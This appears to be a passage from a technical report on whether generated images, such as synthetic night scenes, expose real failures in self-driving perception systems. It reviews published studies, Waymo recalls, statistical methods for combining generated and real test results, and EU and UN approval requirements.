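The difference in precision is misleading because the methods were tested on different numbers of safe cases. The snow rule gave false warnings in 72 of 480 safe cases, or 15%, and the monitor in 183 of 2,848, or 6%. If the snow rule had been tested on 2,848 safe cases and given false warnings at the same rate, it would have given about 427, and its precision would have dropped to 25%.

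All 196 crashes were already in the simulator's data, so the generated images helped predict known failures but revealed no new ones. Such predictions could be useful in a car's warning system. The simulated drives included changes between day and night, but the results do not separate them. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique propose a rule for turning day into night but do not test it.

### Repainting what a simulator shows

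Baresi and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which steering errors can build up until the car leaves the road. They used Udacity's simulator for the physics and a generator to alter the camera images. At each step, the simulator draws the road, the generator turns it into a forest or a night scene, and the driving system chooses a steering angle from the altered image. The simulator then moves the car and draws the next view.

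They tried three ways of repainting:

- **Instruction-editing** changes the whole image to follow a written request.
- **Inpainting** keeps the road's pixels and repaints everything else. The simulator knows exactly which pixels are road.
- **Inpainting with refinement** then partly repaints the whole image, guided by its outlines, so that the road blends into its new surroundings.

These diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, and successive frames could look quite different. Baresi and colleagues solved both problems by training a CycleGAN on 2,000 pairs of original and repainted images for each condition and method. It took 12 milliseconds per image, which lengthened a 2,000-step run from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes. But a CycleGAN redraws the whole image, including the road that inpainting had protected. The OC-TSS filter is meant to catch changes to the road by comparing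 its shape before and after, but in the human survey, about 6% of the images it accepted showed a different road. At that rate, about 120 frames in a run of 2,000 would show the wrong road, and several in a row on a bend could cause a driving system that has no fault to steer off the real one.

They tested four lane-keeping systems in nine conditions with all three methods, which makes 108 simulations. The cars left the road 519 times and hit something 81 times, for a total of 600 failures. Baresi and colleagues grouped the conditions by how far the repainted images were from the systems' training data:

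| Conditions | Instruction-editing | Inpainting | Inpainting with refinement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, summer, afternoon | 35 | 12 | 22 | 69 |
| Autumn, desert, winter | 124 | 24 | 20 | 168 |
| Dust storm, forest, night | 252 | 61 | 50 | 363 |
| All | 411 | 97 | 92 | 600 |

Night is in the group with the most failures (363), but the results don't include a separate figure for night. Dust storms or forests could account for most of those failures.

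Instruction-editing produced 411 of the 600 failures, but people had rated its images the least realistic, and Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that such images may mislead a driving system. Its images of the hardest conditions were also nearly three times as far from the training data as those from the other methods. The failures it produced are therefore the least likely to occur on a real road.

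Some failures may come from the repainting itself. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes resemble the training data, yet the systems failed 69 times in them, or 1.9 times per run. Baresi and colleagues count these failures as weaknesses of the driving systems, but the rate could equally be a rough measure of how many failures a generator causes when it hardly changes the condition. The condition still seems to matter, since failures rose from 1.4 per run in the easiest group to 4.6 in the hardest, excluding instruction-editing.

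The four driving systems also differed in ways that the total number of failures doesn't show. The newest, which uses a vision transformer, had the most failures in the easiest conditions (27) and the fewest in the hardest (56). The Epoch network failed 127 times in the hardest group, including 80 times in the three instruction-edited runs. Those 80 failures probably come from one serious problem, because the car left the road in 35 of the track's 40 sections.

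### Twenty times as many failures as what?

Baresi and colleagues report that repainting revealed 20 times as many failures as the simulator's own conditions, which include different times of day, rain, snow and fog. The ratio of the totals is correct, since the simulator's conditions produced 31 failures, but the researchers do not state how many runs that took. If they ran each system once in each of four simulator conditions, those 16 runs would average 1.9 failures each. The 108 repainted runs averaged 5.6, so repainting would reveal about three times as many failures per run.

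Some of the failures also occurred in sections of the track where the simulator's own conditions had caused none. This is better evidence of new weaknesses than the raw count, although failures in new places may still have the same causes. The comparison provides little evidence about recorded driving, because the baseline is another set of artificial images. Recordings from real nights might have revealed the same weaknesses or different ones.

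Retraining gives some indirect evidence that the failures were not just quirks of the generator. After Baresi and colleagues trained the systems further on both original and repainted images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average. The repainted images must have taught the systems something useful, unless the extra training alone explains the improvement. A comparison with systems given the same extra training on only original images would settle this, but the researchers don't report one.

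The method also leaves the road's grip unchanged, so a car on a repainted winter road brakes as it would in summer. Baresi and colleagues excluded rain and snow from the repainted conditions for this reason. The test can therefore expose errors caused by an unfamiliar scene, but not late braking on ice. This limitation matters less for night scenes, because darkness alone does not make a road slippery.

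A second experiment used CARLA to test InterFuser, a system that drives through city traffic with three cameras and lidar. In ten scenarios without repainting, InterFuser committed no violations. With repainting, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. Here too, the larger number of runs alone could explain the difference, if the baseline was one run of each scenario and the repainted test was one run of each scenario in each of the nine conditions. No violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 per run at the 95% confidence level, and 25 red lights in 90 runs is a rate of 0.28.

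The images may also have been at fault. The filter checked that each traffic light kept its shape, which does not ensure that a red lamp still looked red. InterFuser could still detect other vehicles with lidar, which came straight from the simulator, but lidar cannot detect the colour of a light. That may be why running red lights was so much more common than colliding.

### Rebuilding a failure in the real world

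The most direct way to confirm a failure is to rebuild the scene. Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) did this inside a car in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. They tested vision-language models that describe the cabin from a camera image, including whether the driver is wearing a seat belt and which way a baby seat faces. They made their images with conventional 3D graphics, after trying generative editors that moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera.

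The software searched for failures by altering and recombining the scenes that the models had described worst. It ran a similar number of tests to a method that chose scenes at random. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search ran an average of 563 tests and the random method 538. Descriptions had at least two mistakes in 15.2% of the search's tests, compared with 1.5% of the random method's.

Sorokin and colleagues also grouped the failures by how similar the images were. For Gemini, both methods found failures in every group, so the search found many more failures but, by this measure, no additional kinds. Failures on similar images can have different causes, so the grouping is only a rough guide. Still, it shows that a developer doesn't necessarily learn ten times as much from ten times as many failures.

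To check the results against reality, the researchers rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real vehicle with three volunteers, a baby doll, a suitcase and other props, which took up to six hours. Three people who had not worked on the project agreed that every rebuilt scene matched its rendered version. The researchers then ran one of BMW's prototypes three times on each image and compared its most frequent answers. For 89% of the details, the prototype was either right on both versions or wrong on both.

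That 89% is not the share of failures confirmed, because the sample included scenes the prototype had described correctly. Some arithmetic shows how different the two numbers could be. The prototype had failed on about 62% of the scenes in the search, which would be 33 of the 53. If each of those had one wrong detail out of 12, there would be 33 wrong details among 636. The real and rendered versions disagreed on about 70. The agreement could therefore be 89% even if none of the failures had recurred. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a tester needs a separate figure for failures:

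confirmation rate = failures that recur in the real scene ÷ failures rebuilt

The same procedure would work at night. To recreate the pedestrian in dark clothes 30 metres ahead, the tester would place a dummy on a closed track, match its coat and the street lamps to the generated image, and drive towards it. The test could follow the method used for the DarkDriving recordings, in which an automated car repeated its daytime path at night.

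The tester should repeat the real drive several times, because small changes in position or camera noise may change the result. If a failure occurs half the time, there is a 12.5% chance that it won't appear in three drives and about a 3% chance that it won't appear in five. The tester should also repeat the scene by day. If the detector misses the dummy then too, darkness isn't the cause. If it finds the dummy every time at night, the generator may have rendered the pedestrian badly, or the rebuilt scene may differ from the generated one in a way that affects detection. Measuring the light on the dummy and on the road behind it would help to tell these explanations apart.

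### How the studies compare

| Study | Compared with | Failures reported | Confirmed under the real condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, DeepTest | Unaltered images | 6,339 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, DeepRoad | Unaltered images | 23,453 over 10° | No |
| Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique | Other ways of predicting crashes | 141 of 196 known crashes predicted | No, simulator only |
| Baresi and colleagues, Udacity | Simulator's own conditions (31 failures) | 600 | No |
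| Baresi and colleagues, CARLA | Same scenarios without repainting (0 failures) | 28 | No |
| Volkswagen study | Equal number of real night images | Half a truck labelled as a car | Yes, but the recordings already showed it |
| Sorokin and colleagues | Random rendered scenes | Up to 10 times the random failure rate | 53 scenes rebuilt, including passes |

Only the Volkswagen study by Xu and colleagues compared equal numbers of recorded and generated night images. Its detector mislabelled half a truck in both kinds of image, so the recorded data also exposed that failure. None of these studies confirmed a failure on the road that an equal number of recordings missed.

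Researchers who survey the field describe a similar gap. Song and colleagues think the use of generative AI in testing is at an early stage and that questions about its effectiveness are largely unanswered. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined ten earlier reviews of test scenarios for automated driving and found that all ten listed validation as a major challenge, because there are no standard measures of whether a scenario is good or relevant.

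### Evidence from cars on the road

Companies that operate robotaxis are better placed to make the comparison because they have the recordings, the generators, the test tracks and the cars. A list of controls, such as those of Waymo's world model or Wayve's GAIA-2, shows what a tester can request but not which failures the generated scenes have exposed. To show that generation exposed a new failure, a company would have to publish the failure, the recordings it had already tested and the result of staging the scene with a real car.

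Waymo's 2026 recalls, by contrast, concern failures that happened on real roads. In the spring, the company recalled 3,791 robotaxis because they could drive into floodwater. On faster roads, a car might "slow and then drive into standing water", according to a report from NHTSA, the federal regulator, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). An empty robotaxi had entered a flooded road in San Antonio on 20 April. A creek swept it away and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

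Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the cars might slow down after detecting the water but not stop. The perception system apparently worked, at least in part, and the mistake was in how the car responded. This failure would be hard to expose by testing a detector on single images, but a closed-loop test with generated water could expose it if the generator made the water look too deep to drive through.

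The incident also shows why failures are hard to group. Fox Business dates the first incident in the regulator's account to 20 April, but WPXI describes another robotaxi that had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio on 4 April. The recall concerned faster roads, and the flooded road on 20 April had a 40 mph limit. If the earlier flood was on a slower street, the regulator may have treated it as a separate problem, even though a tester might put both under "flooded road".

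In June, Waymo issued another recall after several incidents of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The cars had passed signs announcing the closures, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 30 November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported recalls of all 4,488 vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had not stayed stopped when police officers signalled them to. The closed lanes resemble the closed ramps in June, but the two failures may not have had the same cause.

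Waymo's recordings included construction zones. The WOD-E2E researchers had searched the company's driving logs for them, along with other rare events, in 2025. A label as broad as "construction zone" can therefore look well covered while a particular case, such as a closed freeway ramp, remains rare or absent. The recalls do not show whether Waymo's recordings included such ramps.

A recall shows that a failure happened despite whatever testing the company had done, but not whether generated tests were to blame. Waymo may never have generated a flooded road at that speed. It may have generated one and seen the car stop, or seen the failure and underestimated how often it would occur. A recall also does not show how many other failures generated tests caught before release, because faults that engineers fix in time do not lead to recalls.

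The regulator estimated that all 3,791 vehicles had the flooding defect because they ran the affected software, not because they had all driven into water. Waymo had restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather by 20 April, before it filed the recall, and a full repair was still in development in May. A recall can be a sign of a serious fault or of a company that reports faults promptly, so neither the number of recalls nor the number of vehicles recalled measures the quality of a company's tests.

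Recalls are more useful as confirmed failures that testers can try to reproduce in generated scenes. Waymo could take the software its cars ran before 20 April, generate flooded roads from recordings made before that date, and see whether the simulated car drives into the water. It could run the same software on an equal number of its older recordings of heavy rain. If only the generated scenes revealed the failure, that would be good evidence that generation can find failures that recordings miss. The repaired software should then pass the same test. The people choosing which conditions to generate should not know about the recall, because knowing about it would lead them to think of floods.

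## Estimating a real failure rate from generated and real tests together

If a detector misses the pedestrian in 25% of 10,000 generated night scenes, its miss rate on the road may be different. The tester chose how many night scenes to generate, so the test set may contain a far larger share of them than real driving does. The detector may also do better or worse on generated night scenes than on real ones. Driving records can correct for the share of night driving, and a small sample of real night scenes can correct for the difference between generated and real images.

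### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

The failure rate on the road is an average over the conditions in the ODD, weighted by how often each one occurs:

overall rate = sum over conditions of p(c) × r(c)

Here p(c) is the share of encounters that happen under condition *c*, and r(c) is the failure rate under that condition. The conditions must not overlap, so a rainy night and a dry night count separately, and the shares must add up to 1.

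Take an invented detector that misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night:

| Where the detector runs | Encounters at night | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of it generated nights | 50% | 11.0% |
| Daytime delivery service | 15% | 4.7% |
| Late-evening taxi service | 60% | 12.8% |

Even if the generated images were perfect, 11% would be the wrong figure for both services.

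A generator can supply scenes for estimating r(c), but p(c) has to come from recorded driving. Measuring p(c) doesn't require bounding boxes around pedestrians, and for night, the time and date of each recording are enough. The units of p(c) and r(c) must match. If r(c) is a failure rate per pedestrian encountered, the share of miles driven at night is the wrong weight, because a car may meet fewer pedestrians per mile after dark.

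Weather is harder to count, especially when it is rare. The vision-language model in the Kitware study missed 28 of 100 rainy images and wrongly labelled 20 of 1,000 clear ones as rainy, so the errors largely cancelled in the total. But if only 1% of the images had been rainy, the same error rates would have produced an estimate of 2.7%, because false alarms from the many clear images would have outnumbered the rainy images. A person would need to check the images labelled as rainy before anyone used the count as a weight.

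Even a perfect count gives an uncertain estimate of frequency if the count is small. With 25 recorded encounters, a fleet's estimate of how often a condition occurs is accurate only to within about 20%, and generating more scenes does not improve it.

Testers can still include a rare condition far more often than a car would meet it, as long as they correct for this when calculating the failure rate. In importance sampling, software picks dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur, then multiplies each result by the scenario's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) uses surrogate models (stand-ins for the vehicle under test) to choose the scenarios. Relying on a single surrogate is risky, according to the paper, because it may perform very differently from the real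 vehicle.

### Correcting the night rate with matched pairs

To correct r(c) for night, the tester needs some scenes in two versions, a real night recording and a generated night image of the same scene. The detector runs on both, and each result counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine such pairs with a larger set that has only the cheap version:

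corrected rate = average generated result over N scenes − average of (generated result − real result) over n pairs

Suppose the detector fails on 25% of the large generated set. In the pairs, it fails on 25% of the generated images and 20% of the real ones. The corrected rate is 0.25 − (0.25 − 0.20) = 0.20, the same as the rate on the real images alone.

The correction makes a difference when the pairs happen to be unusual. If the detector had failed on only 22% of the generated images in the pairs, those scenes would probably be easier than the ones in the large set. The estimate would then rise to 0.25 − (0.22 − 0.20) = 0.23. The generator's average error appears in both terms and cancels, so the estimate is right on average even if the generator makes every night scene too hard.

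Angelopoulos and colleagues designed the method for scientists who have many predictions from a machine-learning model but few measurements. They demonstrated it in fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology. In a night test, the detector's result on the generated image serves as the prediction. For simple averages, the formula is the same as the difference estimator, an older method from survey sampling.

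The precision of the estimate follows from two standard rules. The variance of an average of N independent results is the variance of one result divided by N, and the variances of independent quantities add up, even when one quantity is subtracted from the other. If the large generated set doesn't include the pairs, then

variance = σ²(generated) ÷ N + σ²(difference) ÷ n

The variance of the difference depends on how closely the two results agree within a pair:

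σ²(difference) = σ²(generated) + σ²(real) − 2ρ × σ(generated) × σ(real)

Here ρ is the correlation between the generated and real results. Generating more scenes reduces only the term with N. To reduce the term with n, the tester needs more pairs or a generator whose failures match real ones more closely.

### What 100 pairs are worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 100 independent real night scenes, and the detector fails on 20% of them. For results of 0 or 1, the variance is the failure rate times the success rate, so the standard error from the real scenes alone is

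√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 0.040

The tester also has a generated version of each of these scenes and 10,000 further generated scenes, on which the detector fails 25% of the time. If the correlation within pairs is 0.8, the variance of the difference is

0.1875 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.433 × 0.40 = 0.070

and the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(0.1875 ÷ 10,000 + 0.070 ÷ 100) = 0.027

The tester would need about 220 real scenes to reach the same precision without the generator. But at a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the difference is 0.244 and the standard error rises to 0.050, which is higher than the standard error from using the real scenes alone.

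At a correlation of 0.8, about 19 of the 20 failures in the real scenes also occur in the generated versions, and another 6 occur only in the generated versions. At 0.3, only about 10 of the 20 do, and another 15 occur only in the generated versions. With these failure rates, the correction starts to help at a correlation of about 0.55. The published comparisons of generated and real nights don't show whether any generator reaches that level.

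The tester can avoid the loss at low correlations by giving the generated results less weight:

corrected rate = λ × average generated result + average of (real result − λ × generated result)

At λ = 1, this is the earlier formula, and at λ = 0, it uses only the real scenes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to the evaluation of text, notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to choose λ automatically from the data. With the best possible weight, the variance is

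variance = σ²(real) ÷ n × [1 − ρ² × N ÷ (N + n)]

as Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive for tests of robots and self-driving cars. In the example, the best weights are 0.73 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.27 for a correlation of 0.3:

| Method | Correlation | Standard error | Worth in real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scenes alone | – | 0.040 | 100 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.027 | 220 |
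| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0.3 | 0.050 | 65 |
| Corrected, best λ | 0.8 | 0.024 | 273 |
| Corrected, best λ | 0.3 | 0.038 | 110 |

A weak generator now does no harm, but 10,000 of its scenes are worth only ten real ones. Generating more scenes wouldn't help much either. At a correlation of 0.8, an unlimited number would raise the combined value of the 100 real scenes and the generated ones from 273 real scenes to 278. A difference in failure rates also limits the correlation. If the detector fails on 20% of real scenes and 25% of generated ones, some results must disagree, so the correlation can't exceed 0.87, and the combined set can't be worth more than 400 real scenes.

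The tester must estimate the best weight from the pairs. Luo and colleagues point out that using the same pairs to estimate both the weight and the failure rate introduces a very small bias, which separate data would remove. With only 20 real failures, the estimated weight could also be noticeably different from the best one. The combined estimate is guaranteed to do no worse than real scenes alone only when it uses the best weight.

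### Which scenes the pairs have to represent

The most important assumption is that the pairs represent the kinds of scenes in the large generated set. Suppose a generator makes the detector fail 5 percentage points too often on lit streets and 15 points too often on unlit ones. If the pairs all come from lit streets and the large set contains only unlit ones, the corrected rate will be 10 points too high. The standard error doesn't include this bias, because it measures only random variation.

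This problem is likely to arise at night. The easiest pairs to collect are staged ones, like the DarkDriving recordings of parked cars on a closed test field, while the large set would come from ordinary daytime streets. Night images generated from those streets would also keep their daytime traffic. In the Volkswagen study, the generated nights had half as many cars per image as the real ones. Even a correct estimate for such a set would measure the detector's performance on daytime traffic in the dark. To estimate performance on real nights, the tester has to choose daytime scenes with traffic like that at night, or weight the scenes to match it.

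The tester can reduce the risk by dividing night into narrower conditions, such as lit and unlit streets, correcting the rate in each and combining the results by exposure. But each condition needs its own pairs. Splitting 100 pairs evenly among four conditions leaves 25 in each. The standard error for a 20% failure rate estimated from real scenes alone would then double to 0.080 in each condition.

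The pairs also have to be independent, so *n* should count separate encounters rather than neighbouring video frames. By the earlier estimate, DarkDriving's 9,538 pairs of images are equivalent to about 46 independent pairs. For a 20% failure rate, 46 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.059, while treating all 9,538 as independent would give 0.004.

The developers must not tune the generator on the pairs. A generator adjusted until the detector gives the right results on those 100 scenes will look more accurate there than it is on the other 10,000, so the correction will be too small. The labels within a pair must also match, because the generated image may keep the label of a pedestrian whom annotators could not see in the real image.

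The formula can also understate the uncertainty when failures are rare. If the detector fails on 1% of real nights, 100 real scenes may well contain no failure. If their generated versions contain none either, every difference is zero. With a 1% failure rate on the 10,000 generated scenes, the formula would then give a standard error of 0.001, although the true rate could still be almost 3%. The formula assumes that averages follow a bell-shaped distribution, as they do in large samples, but that is a poor approximation here. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that don't need this approximation.

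A condition with no real examples has no pairs. The tester could apply the correction measured at night to fog, but a generator that makes night scenes too hard may make foggy ones too easy. Staging even a few foggy scenes would provide better evidence than the night correction.

### Use of the correction in driving

Luo and colleagues applied the correction to real driving logs. They paired each recorded drive with a version from a neural reconstruction simulator, which rebuilds the recorded scene and can show it from new camera positions. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. For intersections, they had 138 pairs and 781 additional simulated drives. The correction reduced the variance of the estimated closest distance by 82.9%. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision. On curved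 roads, with 75 pairs and 423 additional drives, the reduction was 69.5%.

These gains depend on correlations above 0.9 between the simulated and real measurements. Correlations this high are easier to achieve when the simulator reproduces a recorded scene than when a generator turns day into night. Distances are also easier to predict than failures, because a simulated distance can be slightly off and still be useful, whereas a small error can turn a detection into a miss.

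Another of their experiments used a measure closer to a failure rate, how often the car came within one second of a collision. It compared two simulations of driving at intersections, an open-loop one that needs little compute and a closed-loop one that needs much more. The correlation between them was only about 0.43. With the experiment's 565 pairs and 1,320 additional open-loop tests, their formula reduces the variance by about 13%.

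Luo and colleagues raised low correlations by training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the scene. In a test with a four-legged robot, this increased the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. For night driving, such a network could learn that generated failures on unlit streets rarely occur in reality. But pairs used to train the network can't also be used to estimate the rate, so the robot experiment had to set aside 50 of its 200 pairs for training. In the driving simulations, the network also improved the correlation when it was trained only on other kinds of scenario, which left all the pairs from the scenario of interest for estimating the rate. A tester with few night pairs might therefore try training the network on pairs from dusk or rain.

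The study doesn't report separate results for night or estimate a real failure rate. The correction is statistically well founded, but none of the driving studies discussed so far, including those that compared generated nights with real ones, tested it on generated night images.

Luo and colleagues also assume that their tests are a random sample of the driving they want to measure, but acknowledge that companies tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenes instead. They stress that estimating the average failure rate is only one part of validation, because a low average can hide rare but severe failures.

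### Small groups without pairs

Some researchers use synthetic test data without pairs. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), by Boris van Breugel and colleagues, addresses groups with too few examples in a test set, such as ethnic minorities in tables of personal records. Its method, 3S Testing, trains a generator on the available test data and uses it to produce more examples of the small groups. A variant combines the generated examples with the real ones. On five datasets, the results closely matched those from a reference set, and for small groups they were more accurate than those from the ordinary test set.

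This can work even if the generator is somewhat wrong, because a small real sample is also often wrong. In the invented example, the generated scenes alone give a failure rate 5 points too high. If the true failure rate is 20%, an estimate from 64 real scenes has a standard error of 5 points. With fewer real scenes, the generated estimate would typically be closer to the truth than the real one. But a tester with 20 real scenes cannot tell whether the generator is off by 5 points or by 25.

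Night images are also harder to generate than tables, because getting the light right on every pedestrian is more difficult than reproducing the relationships between perhaps a few dozen columns.

### What approval rules require

Approval rules for automated vehicles don't prescribe this correction, but they ask for much of the same information. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles. Before virtual tests can support an approval, the manufacturer has to show that the simulation is credible, and this assessment determines what the simulation can be used for. The requirements apply to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", which is broad enough to include an image generator. Among other things, the manufacturer has to:

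- justify the tolerated difference between simulated and real results for the purpose of the test;
- validate the simulation in scenarios that cover as much as possible of the ODD it will be used to test;
- measure the variation in models that involve chance, and be able to repeat any run exactly;
- calculate how uncertain the results are and add safety margins where needed;
- keep each version of the software used for approval and trace every result to its version.

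To repeat a diffusion model's output exactly, the manufacturer would have to store the starting noise or the number that produces it, along with the prompt and the model. That would be difficult with an online image editor that its provider updates without notice.

The regulation sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulated and real results. The manufacturer proposes one, and the approval authority reviews the evidence and may run physical tests. The paired correction would help set the safety margin. In the invented example with a correlation of 0.8 and λ = 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 25%, so a cautious manufacturer would assume a failure rate of 25% instead of 20%. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), added rules for automated parking but left the credibility requirements unchanged.

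The United Nations vehicle forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules require virtual test tools to meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. More than a fifth of the countries would have to object to block it.

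In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), one of the chairs of the group that drafted these rules describes them as relying less on fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case, a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in separate talks on letting virtual tests replace physical ones in UN vehicle rules more generally.

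EU rules also require manufacturers to report every year on how approved vehicles perform on the road, with incidents counted per hour of operation or per kilometre driven. Manufacturers have to show that this performance is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on sale. If a manufacturer had estimated a vehicle's failure rate at night partly from generated scenes, these reports could reveal a large error in the estimate, but only after the cars had driven among real pedestrians.
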